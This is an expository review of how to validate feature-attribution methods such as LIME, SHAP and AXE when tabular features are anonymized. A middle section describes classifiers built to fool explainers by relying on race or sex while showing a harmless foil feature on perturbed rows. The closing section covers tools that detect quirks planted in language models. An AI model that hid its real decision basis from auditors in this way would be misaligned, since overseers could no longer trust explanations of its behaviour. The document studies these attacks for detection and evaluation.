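# Validating explanation methods when the meaning of the input features is unknown

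## What an analyst loses when features have no names

Machine-learning models for tabular data predict an outcome from columns, or features, such as the amount of a purchase, the age of a borrower or the result of a blood test. The most accurate models are usually too complicated to interpret directly, so analysts run a separate procedure, called an explanation method, to find out which features produced a given prediction. These explanations can be wrong, and the most common way to catch a bad one is to ask whether it makes sense, which requires knowing the column names. Banks, hospitals and advertisers often release data without those names, so anyone who works with such data has to judge explanations by other means.

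Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, used the IEEE-CIS dataset, a public collection of card transactions of which 3.49% are fraudulent. Its providers could not explain all 433 features because of their security terms. Before computing any explanations, the researchers dropped 409 features and kept 24 that had some description of their values, so that the explanations would be easier to understand. The 24 still include nine columns labelled M1 to M9, which record matches between details such as the names on a card, and several numeric identity columns with labels of the form id_x.

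Psychoula and colleagues also needed a ground truth, a correct answer to score explanations against. They trained a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and turns the sum into a probability, and used its ten most important features as the correct answer. Then they explained a single transaction with two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. Seven of LIME's top ten features were on the list, as were eight of SHAP's. Two random lists of ten from 24 features share about four on average, so both results are well above chance. For an autoencoder and an isolation forest, two models that look for unusual transactions without using fraud labels, SHAP's top ten matched only four, about what chance would give.

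Both numbers are hard to interpret. In the study, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.533, meaning it ranked a random fraud above a random genuine payment about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its weights are therefore a poor guide to fraud. They describe the logistic regression exactly, but a random forest trained on the same data may use other features. A correct explanation of the forest would then disagree with the list and score lower as a result.

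### Names, codes and mixtures

An anonymized feature is an input column whose real-world meaning the data's owner keeps from the analyst. The mildest way to do this is to remove only the column names, so that "age" becomes x12 and the values stay the same. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) uses x12 as its example of an unreadable feature, one whose label means nothing to the reader. Removing names often hides little, because the values can hint at what the column measures. For example, whole numbers between 18 and 95 in a loan dataset are probably ages.

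Owners can go further and code the values, one column at a time. Each country name becomes a label such as v1 or a string of random-looking characters. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes a numeric column's units. Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, points out that analysts do this to their own data as routine preparation, and that afterwards a doctor can no longer read an effect as added risk per kilogram of body weight. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) combines removed names with coded categories: features become a01 and a02, categories become v1 and v2, and numeric values, missing entries and row order are unchanged. The Criteo advertising data are a well-known industrial example of the same kind. This coding keeps the columns separate, so if the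 code is one-to-one, an effect that depended on both age and income now depends on both a01 and a02.

Mixing the columns together destroys more. In the standard example, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *creditcard*, released 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.172%) are frauds. Confidentiality prevented them from publishing the original columns, so they published V1 to V28, the output of a principal component analysis (PCA), and left only Time and Amount as they were. PCA finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Each component is a weighted sum of the original columns (after subtracting their means):

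V1 = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

The release contains neither the PCA weights nor the names of the original features. Kulatilleke (2022) concludes in *Credit card fraud detection* that nobody can get semantic information out of the components. In *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, Hayat and Magnier (2025) criticize an earlier study for claiming to rebuild the original data from the components alone, which would require the original data and the fitted PCA model. Even the owner, who has both, is not much better off when reading an explanation because, as Salih notes, each original feature spreads over several components, so an important V1 does not clearly identify an important original feature. Mixing the features can also change which columns interact, which matters a good deal for checks that rely on interactions.

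### What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME and SHAP both produce attributions, which give each feature one score for its contribution to a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input row, runs the complex model on each, and fits a small, transparent model, often a weighted sum, to its outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original. The small model's coefficients are the attribution.

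Wu and Wang (2021), in *Locally Interpretable One-Class Anomaly Detection for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, applied LIME to the components V1 to V28. Their detector includes a network that learns to reproduce genuine transactions, so a large reproduction error signals fraud. For one fraudulent payment, LIME ranked V1 first. By their interpretation, raising V1 from −16.60 to −2.73 would reduce the error from 156.35 to 132.43. A fraud investigator can't use this result, because nobody outside the data's owners knows what would have to change about a payment for V1 to rise by 14.

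SHAP comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Lundberg and Lee. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint profit among players. Here the players are features and the profit is the model's output. Write v(S) for the average output when only the features in the set S are known. Now put the features in some order, reveal them one at a time, and record how much v changes when feature i arrives. If B is the set of features that came before i, then

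φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)

and φᵢ is the SHAP score of feature i. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the theorem behind the method. The theorem asks for three properties: the scores and a base value add up to the prediction; a feature that equals its reference value scores zero; and a feature's score never falls when a change of model raises its contribution to every set. Once v is fixed, only the Shapley values satisfy all of them. The choice of v stays open.

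When SHAP treats a feature's value as unknown, it usually substitutes values from background data, a set of reference rows. Psychoula and colleagues compared a background of genuine transactions with one of frauds. Explanations of the simpler models (naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree) stayed fairly consistent, while those of random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks changed more. An all-black picture is a common reference point for images, but the researchers found no obvious equivalent for payments.

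*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for a linear model's SHAP values, using the version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features: φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its value in the row being explained, and μᵢ its average value. A feature therefore scores zero in any row where it takes its average value, however large its weight. This exposes another weakness in the fraud benchmark. Logistic regression is linear before the final conversion to a probability, so even a perfect SHAP explanation of that model for one transaction may not list the features with the largest weights.

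### Interactions

Suppose a fraud model adds 2 points to a payment's risk score when the amount is large, 3 points when the device is new, and a further 4 when both are true. If a and b are 1 when their respective conditions are true and 0 otherwise, the model is f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + 4ab. The terms 2a and 3b are main effects, which each depend on one feature alone. The term 4ab is an interaction, because it can't be written as a function of a plus a function of b. Its size is the score with both conditions present, minus the score for each condition alone, plus the score with neither, which gives 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4. The same calculation gives zero for a model without an interaction.

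Consider a SHAP explanation of a large purchase from a new device, with small purchases from known devices as background. The amount adds 2 points if revealed first and 6 if revealed second, so its score is 4. The device adds 3 or 7, so its score is 5. But the model 4a + 5b, which has no interaction, gets the same two scores for this payment. An attribution includes the joint effect in the individual scores, and the reader cannot recover it from them.

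The 4 points would still be there if the columns were called x1 and x2 instead of "amount" and "device". An analyst can therefore study a model's interaction structure, the list of which features interact, without knowing what any of them means, and can check whether an explanation agrees with it. So interactions look promising as a substitute for the missing right answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

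Whether missing names matter depends on which quality of an explanation the analyst is assessing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge then relies on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

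Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model well enough for that, they would not need the explanation. They can only report whether it looks right to them, which is plausibility. Explanations that people write in advance as correct answers fail for a similar reason. They describe what a model ought to do, but a good method must also explain wrong predictions.

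Even if people do better work with an explanation than without it, the explanation may not reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the more plausible-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as something the explainer has an incentive to seek, and calls pursuing it in AI explanations an ethical issue.

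If this is correct, an analyst with unnamed columns has lost nothing that a faithfulness test should use. The rule is strict, but a case in Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, suggests why it is worth keeping. A language model assigned protocols for brain scans, and an attribution method marked the words behind each choice. Deleting the marked words badly damaged the model's performance, so the method seems to have found words the model relied on. Experts who reviewed the marked words found that they often left out the clinically decisive concepts and included generic or spurious terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the marks frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. The evidence is at least as consistent with the marks being accurate and the model relying on the wrong words.

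### Is it bad to lose the names?

Checking whether an explanation is plausible can still reveal mistakes. Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse. A linear model with over 400 features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the researchers showed the screeners how much each feature contributed. One expert objected to a line showing that two missing parental birth dates sharply lowered the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". Without feature names, the line would have shown only that x12 lowered the risk, and nobody would have had grounds to object. Contributions in a linear model are easy to compute exactly, so the problem is more likely to lie in the model, or in how the records came to have gaps, than in the explanation. Finding such problems is a large part of why people want explanations.

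Feature names can also give people false reassurance. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then an explanation that omitted both and included features experts like to see, such as prior jail time and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's actual rules. Afroogh and colleagues describe the underlying habit as confirmation bias, in which people assume the model relied on the features they would have considered important. Without feature names, people can't make that assumption, but the experts also couldn't have noticed race and gender in the actual rules.

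Some researchers hide feature names on purpose. *It's 2025* (2025) tests whether people and language models can classify data using rules written in ordinary prose. One dataset is the Titanic passenger list. People already know that men and third-class passengers were unlikely to survive, so a good rule would be weak evidence of learning from examples. The experimenters therefore renamed, rescaled and relabelled the features, and translated some of the rules back only after the experiment.

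*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* estimates how much feature names help a language model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, worked on eight datasets with the original names and again with coded ones, using the same 250 training rows each time and repeating the comparison ten times per dataset. Average test error rose by 1.1 percentage points without the names. The largest increase was 3.3 points, on data about whether water is safe to drink. But error fell by 2.2 points (± 1.1) on the college data and by 0.6 points on the stroke data. Prior knowledge helped more often than it hurt, but feature names can evidently also mislead a model.

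### Right about what?

An explanation can be tested against at least three targets: the fitted model, the data-generating process (the true relation that produced the labels), and the world that the columns describe. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) accepts both the model and structures in the data as legitimate things to explain. Results can mislead when an analyst treats a test against one target as a test against another.

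Chen and colleagues show that the explanation that best describes a model can be worse at describing the data. They compared two versions of SHAP. The interventional version breaks the correlations between known and unknown features, so a feature the model never uses scores zero. The observational version keeps those correlations and can give an unused feature a nonzero score because it is correlated with a used one. In their first experiment, they trained a model to predict loan default, then set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants to know why the bank's model turned them down should prefer that version.

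For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. This time the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gave some of the credit to genes the lasso had left out. The scoring did not use the genes' names. They knew the right answer because they had written the data-generating process themselves, whereas an analyst with real fraud labels does not know the process that produced them.

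A model can be evidence about the process that generated its data even when nobody has specified that process. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that the best possible predictor under squared error is the average outcome given the features, E[Y | X], which is a property of the data, not of any particular model. A well-trained model approximates this average, so a suitable summary of the model approximates a fact about the data. The summary has some error because the model is imperfect and some because it is computed from finitely many rows. This reasoning doesn't require feature names, but it yields only associations, and inferring causes requires further assumptions.

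An analyst needs feature names to draw conclusions about the world from data. Freiesleben and colleagues describe an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills among pupils in Portuguese schools. She uses the grade in Portuguese as her measure of language skill. Later she shifts those grades up and down by up to three points, to reflect what she knows about inconsistent marking and good and bad days. If the column had been called x7, her neural network would have predicted mathematics grades equally well and she could still have plotted the predictions against x7, but she could not have concluded anything about language.

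An attribution can also describe a model correctly and still mislead readers about the world. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model in which age has no direct relationship with default, but other useful features vary with age. The model uses age to subtract that variation, so age gets a high score. It would be a mistake to read the score as "older people default more" (or less), and this mistake is easier to make when the column has a name.

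Feature names also matter for auditing a fitted model. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast the scientist, who wants to learn from a model, with the auditor, who distrusts it and checks it against known facts or legal and ethical norms. An auditor with unnamed columns can still find out whether the model depends on x7, but cannot tell whether x7 is race, in which case the dependence may be illegal.

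## Tests that do not need the feature meanings

An analyst can test whether a model depends on x7 without knowing what x7 means, by changing its value and checking whether the prediction changes. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence that their method worked. Nobody can judge an anecdote about a feature whose meaning is unknown, so explanations of anonymized data need numerical tests.

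### Perturbation tests

*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, includes two tests that build on this idea. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, starts from one row and its explanation. The tester picks the k features with the largest scores, adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to their values and leaves the rest of the row alone. Running the model on the altered row x′ gives the gap:

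PGI = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over many draws of the noise

The tester repeats this for every k and reports the area under the resulting curve. A high value means that the prediction changes when the supposedly important features change. PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, instead keeps the top k features fixed and adds noise to all the others. A low PGU is better.

Other tests in this family differ in small ways that can change the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only the top features remain. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that comprehensiveness keeps the sign of the change, while PGI and PGU discard it. Suppose removing x7 raises a risk score by 10 points. For an explanation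 that ranks x7 first, the same change raises its PGI score and lowers its comprehensiveness score.

### Why perturbation tests can be circular

LIME and SHAP also alter rows and run the model on the results. Rawal and colleagues argue that perturbation tests therefore favour explainers that use the same alterations. Their argument treats an explanation as a set of weights w that predicts how the model will respond near the row x. The error of the explanation is

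error(w) = the average of F( f(x′), f(x) + w·(x′ − x) ) over the altered rows x′

where F measures the disagreement between the model's real output and the predicted one. Now define an explainer that simply picks the w with the smallest error. It wins this test by construction. If F is the squared difference and the altered rows come from Gaussian noise, the winner is LIME. As the noise shrinks to nothing, the winner becomes the gradient, the list of the model's slopes at x. If the altered rows swap some of the row's values for the column averages, with suitable weights, the winner is SHAP. A tester who chooses the alterations has then also chosen the best explainer.

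Rawal and colleagues regard PGI as interchangeable with LIME, except that PGI uses Gaussian noise and absolute differences. This slightly overstates the similarity, since PGI measures how far the prediction moves and never checks a predicted response. But the bias is easy to reproduce with the model f = 3x₁ + x₂, where both features average 0, and a row with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The gradient is (3, 1) and ranks x₁ first. The SHAP scores are (0, 2), because x₁ is at its average, so SHAP ranks x₂ first. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, moving x₁ changes the output by 0.24 on average and moving x₂ changes it by 0.08, so at k = 1 the gradient's PGI is three times SHAP's. If the tester replaces the top feature with its average instead, x₁ produces no change and x₂ a change of 2, so SHAP scores higher. Both explanations describe the model exactly, but the gradient measures sensitivity to small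 changes and SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so the choice of perturbation determines which one scores better.

*Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) shows the same thing on real models. It builds a ranking of features by greedily maximizing a squared version of PGI, then compares that ranking with SHAP's on the same measure. The greedy ranking almost always scored higher, even when the test used more or less noise than the ranking was built with. Because the ranking was built to do well on this measure, its higher score is not evidence that it explains the models better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a simpler example, in which some evaluators check whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction, a test that SHAP passes by definition.

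Rawal and colleagues also ran PGI and PGU on seven explainers, one of which assigned scores at random, using four datasets on credit, income and criminal justice. A usable test should rank the random explainer clearly last, but PGI and PGU ranked it rather well.

### AXE

The alternative that Rawal and colleagues propose, AXE, never runs the model on an altered row. It needs only the dataset, the model's predictions for it and the explanations. For each row, the tester

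1. takes the n features with the largest absolute scores in that row's explanation,
2. finds the k rows nearest to it, measuring distance in those n columns only,
3. predicts the model's output for the row from the model's outputs for those neighbours, and
4. checks whether that matches what the model really predicted.

The AXE score is the share of rows where the nearest-neighbour prediction matches the model's prediction. Each row gets its own nearest-neighbour model, because each explanation may name different features. The search must exclude the row itself, which would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour. As with PGI, the tester can repeat the procedure for every n and report the area under the curve. The idea comes from user studies in which good explanations helped people predict what a model would do.

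Rawal and colleagues compared four explanations of a neural network's prediction that one patient was diabetic, using each explanation's top four features and five neighbours. Each explanation's score was the share of those neighbours with the same prediction as the patient. SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients (which averages slopes along a path from a reference input) 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4.

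To show why they distrust PGI, they also constructed a case in which the data form four clusters around (±2, ±2) and the model outputs 1 if X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. At the point (2, 2), an explanation identifying X₁ as important gets an AXE score near 1, and one identifying X₂ gets about 0.5. PGI is zero for both explanations until the noise is wide enough to push X₁ below zero, and noise that wide often produces points in the empty space between the clusters. This happens partly because the model outputs only 0 or 1. A model that outputs probabilities, as *OpenXAI* assumes, would usually show some change under small noise. But the dilemma about noise width would remain, and tuning the width properly would require already knowing the right explanation.

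### Models built to deceive

The strongest evidence for AXE comes from models designed to fool explainers. In an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019, a model uses a protected feature such as race or sex to decide real cases, but switches to a harmless "foil" feature on the odd-looking rows that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanation is based mostly on those rows, so it names the foil.

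Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the attack on German credit data, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and a dataset on crime in US communities, producing ten deceptive models with one or two foils each. They wrote the explanations by hand, so that some named the protected feature as most important and others named a foil. A test passed if the correct explanations scored better on average than the false ones. AXE passed all ten comparisons, with scores of 0.955 to 1.000 for correct explanations and 0.680 to 0.765 for false ones. PGI failed three and PGU failed seven. Some of PGU's failures were very narrow. In one COMPAS case, the correct explanation scored 0.481 and the false one 0.479, where lower is better. PGI failed by a larger margin on the credit model built to fool LIME, where the foil scored 0.148 and the protected feature 0.032.

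PGI correctly measured that model's behaviour on perturbed rows, where the model does respond to the foil. The result shows that PGI can give more weight to behaviour on rows that never occur than to the behaviour that affects people. It is weaker evidence about AXE in general, because each of the ten models used only one feature on real data. Neighbours that match on that feature nearly always get the same prediction, which is the easiest case for AXE.

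### Copies and exclusive-ors

In the following harder, invented cases, all columns contain only 0s and 1s, and c is a coin toss unrelated to the output. In the first model, the output equals a, and b is an exact copy of a that the model never reads. In the others, a and b are independent coin tosses. An exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and an OR outputs 1 when at least one is. The table shows how an explanation that names a, b or c as the single most important feature scores on a perturbation test that flips that feature, and on an AXE test with n = 1 and many neighbours.

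| Model | Flip test: a, b, c | AXE: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Output = a, and b is a copy of a | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| a XOR b | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| a OR b, in a row where both are 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.75 |

AXE cannot distinguish the copy from the column that the model uses, because both give the same neighbours. The only way to separate them is to change one without the other, but that creates a row unlike any in the data, which AXE is designed to avoid. This is a serious problem for an auditor if, for example, ethnicity is a near-copy of postcode, because AXE gives almost the same score to an explanation that names either one. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) recommends AXE for comparing models that predict about equally well but may work differently inside. AXE can do this only where the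 models' predictions differ. If two models make identical predictions on the dataset, AXE receives identical inputs and gives any explanation the same score for both, whichever columns they use.

When the output is the exclusive-or of a and b, AXE at n = 1 cannot distinguish a or b from the useless input c, because half the rows that match on any one of them have output 1. At n = 2 it can, since the pair a and b scores 1 and the pair a and c scores 0.5. Averaged over n = 1, 2 and 3, the ranking a, b, c scores 0.83 and the ranking a, c, b scores 0.67, so the area under the curve rewards the correct ranking, though less than it should. The flip test identifies a and b individually at k = 1 but fails at k = 2. Flipping both leaves the exclusive-or unchanged, so the correct pair scores 0 and the pair a and c scores 1. Redrawing the values at random instead of flipping them gives the two pairs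 equal scores, which is hardly better.

The OR case comes from *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to argue against tests that remove features one by one. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so whichever is removed first looks useless. Exclusive-or and OR both contain interactions, but they cause opposite tests to fail. An analyst who doesn't know which interactions a model contains therefore cannot know which of these tests to trust.

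Retraining is another way to avoid running a model on rows unlike its training data. In the ROAR procedure ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the tester deletes the top-ranked features from the entire dataset and trains a new model on what is left. A large loss of accuracy counts as evidence for the explanation. Zhou and colleagues note that a correct explanation can look wrong under this test when features are interchangeable. If the original model used x₁ and a new model does just as well with x₂, accuracy doesn't fall. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found that ROAR also leaves in features with strongly negative scores, because it deletes those with the highest scores first. The remaining features often carry a lot of information about the label, which helps explain why many popular explainers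 had scored no better than random under ROAR. In an image example with 90% of the input removed, ranking by absolute score brought the retrained accuracy to 6% below random removal, as one would expect from a sound explanation.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and retrain on those. This fixes the problem of negative scores, but b, a copy of a, would still pass, since a new model can learn from b whatever the old one learned from a. Retraining also changes the test, which then measures how much information the data contain about the label. The original model may have ignored much of that information.

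### Where feature meanings return

None of these tests requires column names, but each depends on choices that people normally make by knowing what the columns mean. Perturbation tests need replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) studies two such tests that are common for images. Deletion replaces features in order of importance, and insertion starts from a blank input and restores them. The paper finds that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to the replacement. Zero is an ordinary value for a bank balance and the average in a standardized column, while in a column of codes it may be a category or mark a missing value. Gaussian noise avoids the choice of a replacement value, but its size must still be chosen. The components of the credit-card data described earlier are in order of decreasing variance, so noise of one fixed size disturbs V28 much more, relative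 to its normal range, than V1.

AXE needs distances instead. Rawal and colleagues define every input as a real number, which doesn't specify how far apart two categories are. If a column contains the codes 1, 2 and 3, subtraction puts category 1 closer to 2 than to 3. That may be sensible for levels of education, but not for countries. Treating all categories as equally far apart suits countries but discards the order of the education levels. An analyst who knew what the column meant could easily choose between the two. Scale also matters when n is 2 or more. If x3 runs from 0 to 1 and x4 from 0 to 25,000, x4 almost entirely determines the nearest neighbours. Standardizing both columns assumes they should have equal influence, which is also a guess. The experiment with deceptive models used n = 1, where scale makes no difference, so it could not reveal this problem.

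The hardest choice is deciding which combinations of values are realistic. When the columns are labelled, an analyst can see that a row describing a pregnant man is impossible. If they are called x7 and x12, the analyst can only look for rows where both are 1, and a combination may be missing because it is rare. Suppose each column is 1 in 2% of 5,000 rows. If the columns were independent, we would expect about two rows with 1 in both, and there would be about a 14% chance of finding none. The absence of a combination is therefore weak evidence that it cannot occur, and a perturbation test that discards rows with unseen combinations may discard the ones that would show an interaction.

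Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this problem by using synthetic data. Every feature takes one of a fixed set of evenly spaced values, and every combination is allowed. To measure a feature's true importance in a row, they lower it by one step and record the change in the model's output. The altered row is always valid, and nobody has to choose a replacement value. This ground truth is about the model, not the data-generating process. But when the step is as small as one hundredth of the range, as in their tabular experiment, the recorded change is close to a derivative. The ground truth therefore favours explainers that resemble the gradient, and the circularity objection applies again.

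### Probes

An evaluator can plant something in a dataset, instead of inventing all of it, and see whether a method reacts correctly. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, describes the best-known example, a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference in which 78 research groups had 13 weeks to classify five datasets using as few features as possible. The organizers hid what the datasets and features were so that experts in a field would have no advantage. They also added probes, which are artificial features with no predictive value, drawn from distributions that resembled those of the real features. Probes made up 30% of the columns in the mass-spectrometry and digit-recognition data, 50% in the text and drug-discovery data, and 96% in a fifth dataset, Madelon.

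A method that selects features at random will pick probes in proportion to their number, and a good method will pick few. This test needs no knowledge of the real features. The winning entry had the lowest average error, 6.84%, but it used 80.3% of the features on average, and 47.8% of those were probes. Another entry by one of the same researchers used only 4.7% of the features, of which 2.9% were probes, and had an error of 8.20%. Guyon and colleagues concluded that removing meaningless features is not critical for good predictions. The winners sometimes compressed the columns with PCA, which draws on all of them at once, so their high share of probes partly reflects the use of PCA. Still, a model's accuracy does not guarantee that the features it uses are informative.

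A probe therefore tests an explanation against the data-generating process, so the result can be wrong about the model. If a model has overfitted and uses a probe, a faithful explanation will show this and be scored lower for it. Probes also catch only false alarms involving the probes themselves, so they can't show that a method missed an informative feature or picked a real column that is equally useless. Plain probes don't copy the correlations between real columns, a problem that the later knockoff technique addresses.

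Madelon is the only one of the five datasets for which the organizers knew exactly which features were informative. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MADELON* (2008) describes 32 clusters of data, one at each corner of a five-dimensional cube, with each corner randomly labeled +1 or −1. The five coordinates are the informative features. The organizers added 15 linear combinations of them and 480 probes, then shuffled the columns. The repository still gives no information about individual attributes, "to avoid biasing the feature selection process".

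This design combines both of the hard cases above. Guyon and colleagues built Madelon so that no feature is informative by itself. Knowing one coordinate narrows the 32 corners to 16, but their random labels are still mixed, much as knowing one input of an exclusive-or doesn't help predict its output. An AXE test with n = 1 should therefore barely separate an informative column from a probe. The 15 combinations add redundancy, as the copies did. Five of the 20 useful columns are normally enough to work out all five coordinates, so many selections are equally good and a model may rely on any of them. Madelon can therefore show whether a method favors the 20 useful columns over the 480 probes (a random choice of 20 columns would contain fewer than one useful column on average), but not whether it found the columns a particular model used.

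### Altering real data

Real data with a planted signal are closer to practice than Madelon. Zhou and colleagues forced a model to use the signal, so that they knew what the model relied on as well as what the data contained. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin toss, which made the birds useless for prediction. Then they altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. The expected accuracy on such data is at most 50% without using the alteration, so a model that reaches 95% must rely on it almost entirely. Nearly all of an attribution should then fall in the region where the alteration can appear. This also applies to unaltered images, since a model can use the absence of a watermark to predict a negative label.

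Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which means trying an explanation method on a model that is certain to use a known feature before explaining the real model. They tested five attribution methods on the 70 of 100 image models that passed 95% accuracy, and none reliably put its scores in the right region. SHAP did best, with 69% of its scores in a region that covered 40% of the image on average, where random scores would have put 40%. They also gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Classifiers learned this with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the classifiers' attention weights, which some researchers read as explanations. Models that first select a few words and then classify using only those did far better at finding the articles, but they also picked decoy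 articles that had no connection with the label.

These experiments are several years old and concern images and text, but the procedure doesn't require knowing what any feature means. An analyst with columns x1 to x40 could assign each label by coin toss and make x7 the only column that predicts it, or make the label depend jointly on x7 and x12. This dry run tests the explanation method but does not directly test the explanation of the original model, because training on the new labels produces a different model.

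Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question what success in such a test means. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another it appeared on half of each, and in the last it was absent. The networks trained with the informative watermark clearly relied on it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 on images where the watermark carried no information. A good attribution method should give the watermark more importance in those networks than in the others.

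Five methods barely distinguished informative watermarks from uninformative ones. Whether a test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the relative importance of that region, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. All five methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks, and so did an edge-detecting filter that does not use the network. A test with only the informative watermark would therefore have made the methods appear to work.

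Some of the watermark's importance in the uninformative version could be legitimate if the networks used it to subtract unwanted variation, as the earlier loan model did with age. This can't explain why watermarks received even more importance in networks trained without them. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and the default settings of each method, so the exact percentages may not hold for other networks or settings. They conclude that the methods respond mainly to what stands out in an image.

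In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour scale, so that dark pixels got high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures contained the same information and the networks classified them equally well. Yet adding the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP, a variant of SHAP for neural networks, gave to the watermarked area, whereas it had raised it on the original scale. The signs of PCA components in coded data are just as arbitrary, and the owner of the card data could have published −V1 instead of V1. A method that depends on the size of the raw number may then explain the same payment differently. A version of SHAP that takes its replacement values from background rows would not have this problem, because the background would change sign too.

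Clark and colleagues warn that planted signals which stand out, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, can inflate a method's score in a benchmark. An extreme value in a table would stand out similarly, since the SHAP score in a linear model grows with a value's distance from the average. A planted signal should therefore have the same range and distribution as a real column, as the probes of 2003 did. For example, the analyst could reorder the values of x7 so that high ones fall in rows with positive labels. This keeps the column's distribution but breaks its correlations with other columns, and may create impossible combinations of values that nobody can recognize without the feature names.

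### From planted signals to natural ones

A planted signal is artificial, however well it is disguised. Earlier researchers had trained hidden quirks into language models, and three tools that read a model's internal activity had helped to find them. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated investigator looked for odd responses, edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in one of 30.

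The researchers then gave another language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The tools did not improve its predictions, probably because a natural cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, whereas a planted quirk shows up as something foreign, such as a secret word that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. The difficulty with a natural cause is linking it to the behaviour. When a claim was true, one tool's output included such a link only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points when the cause was a planted hint and 2 points on more general questions.

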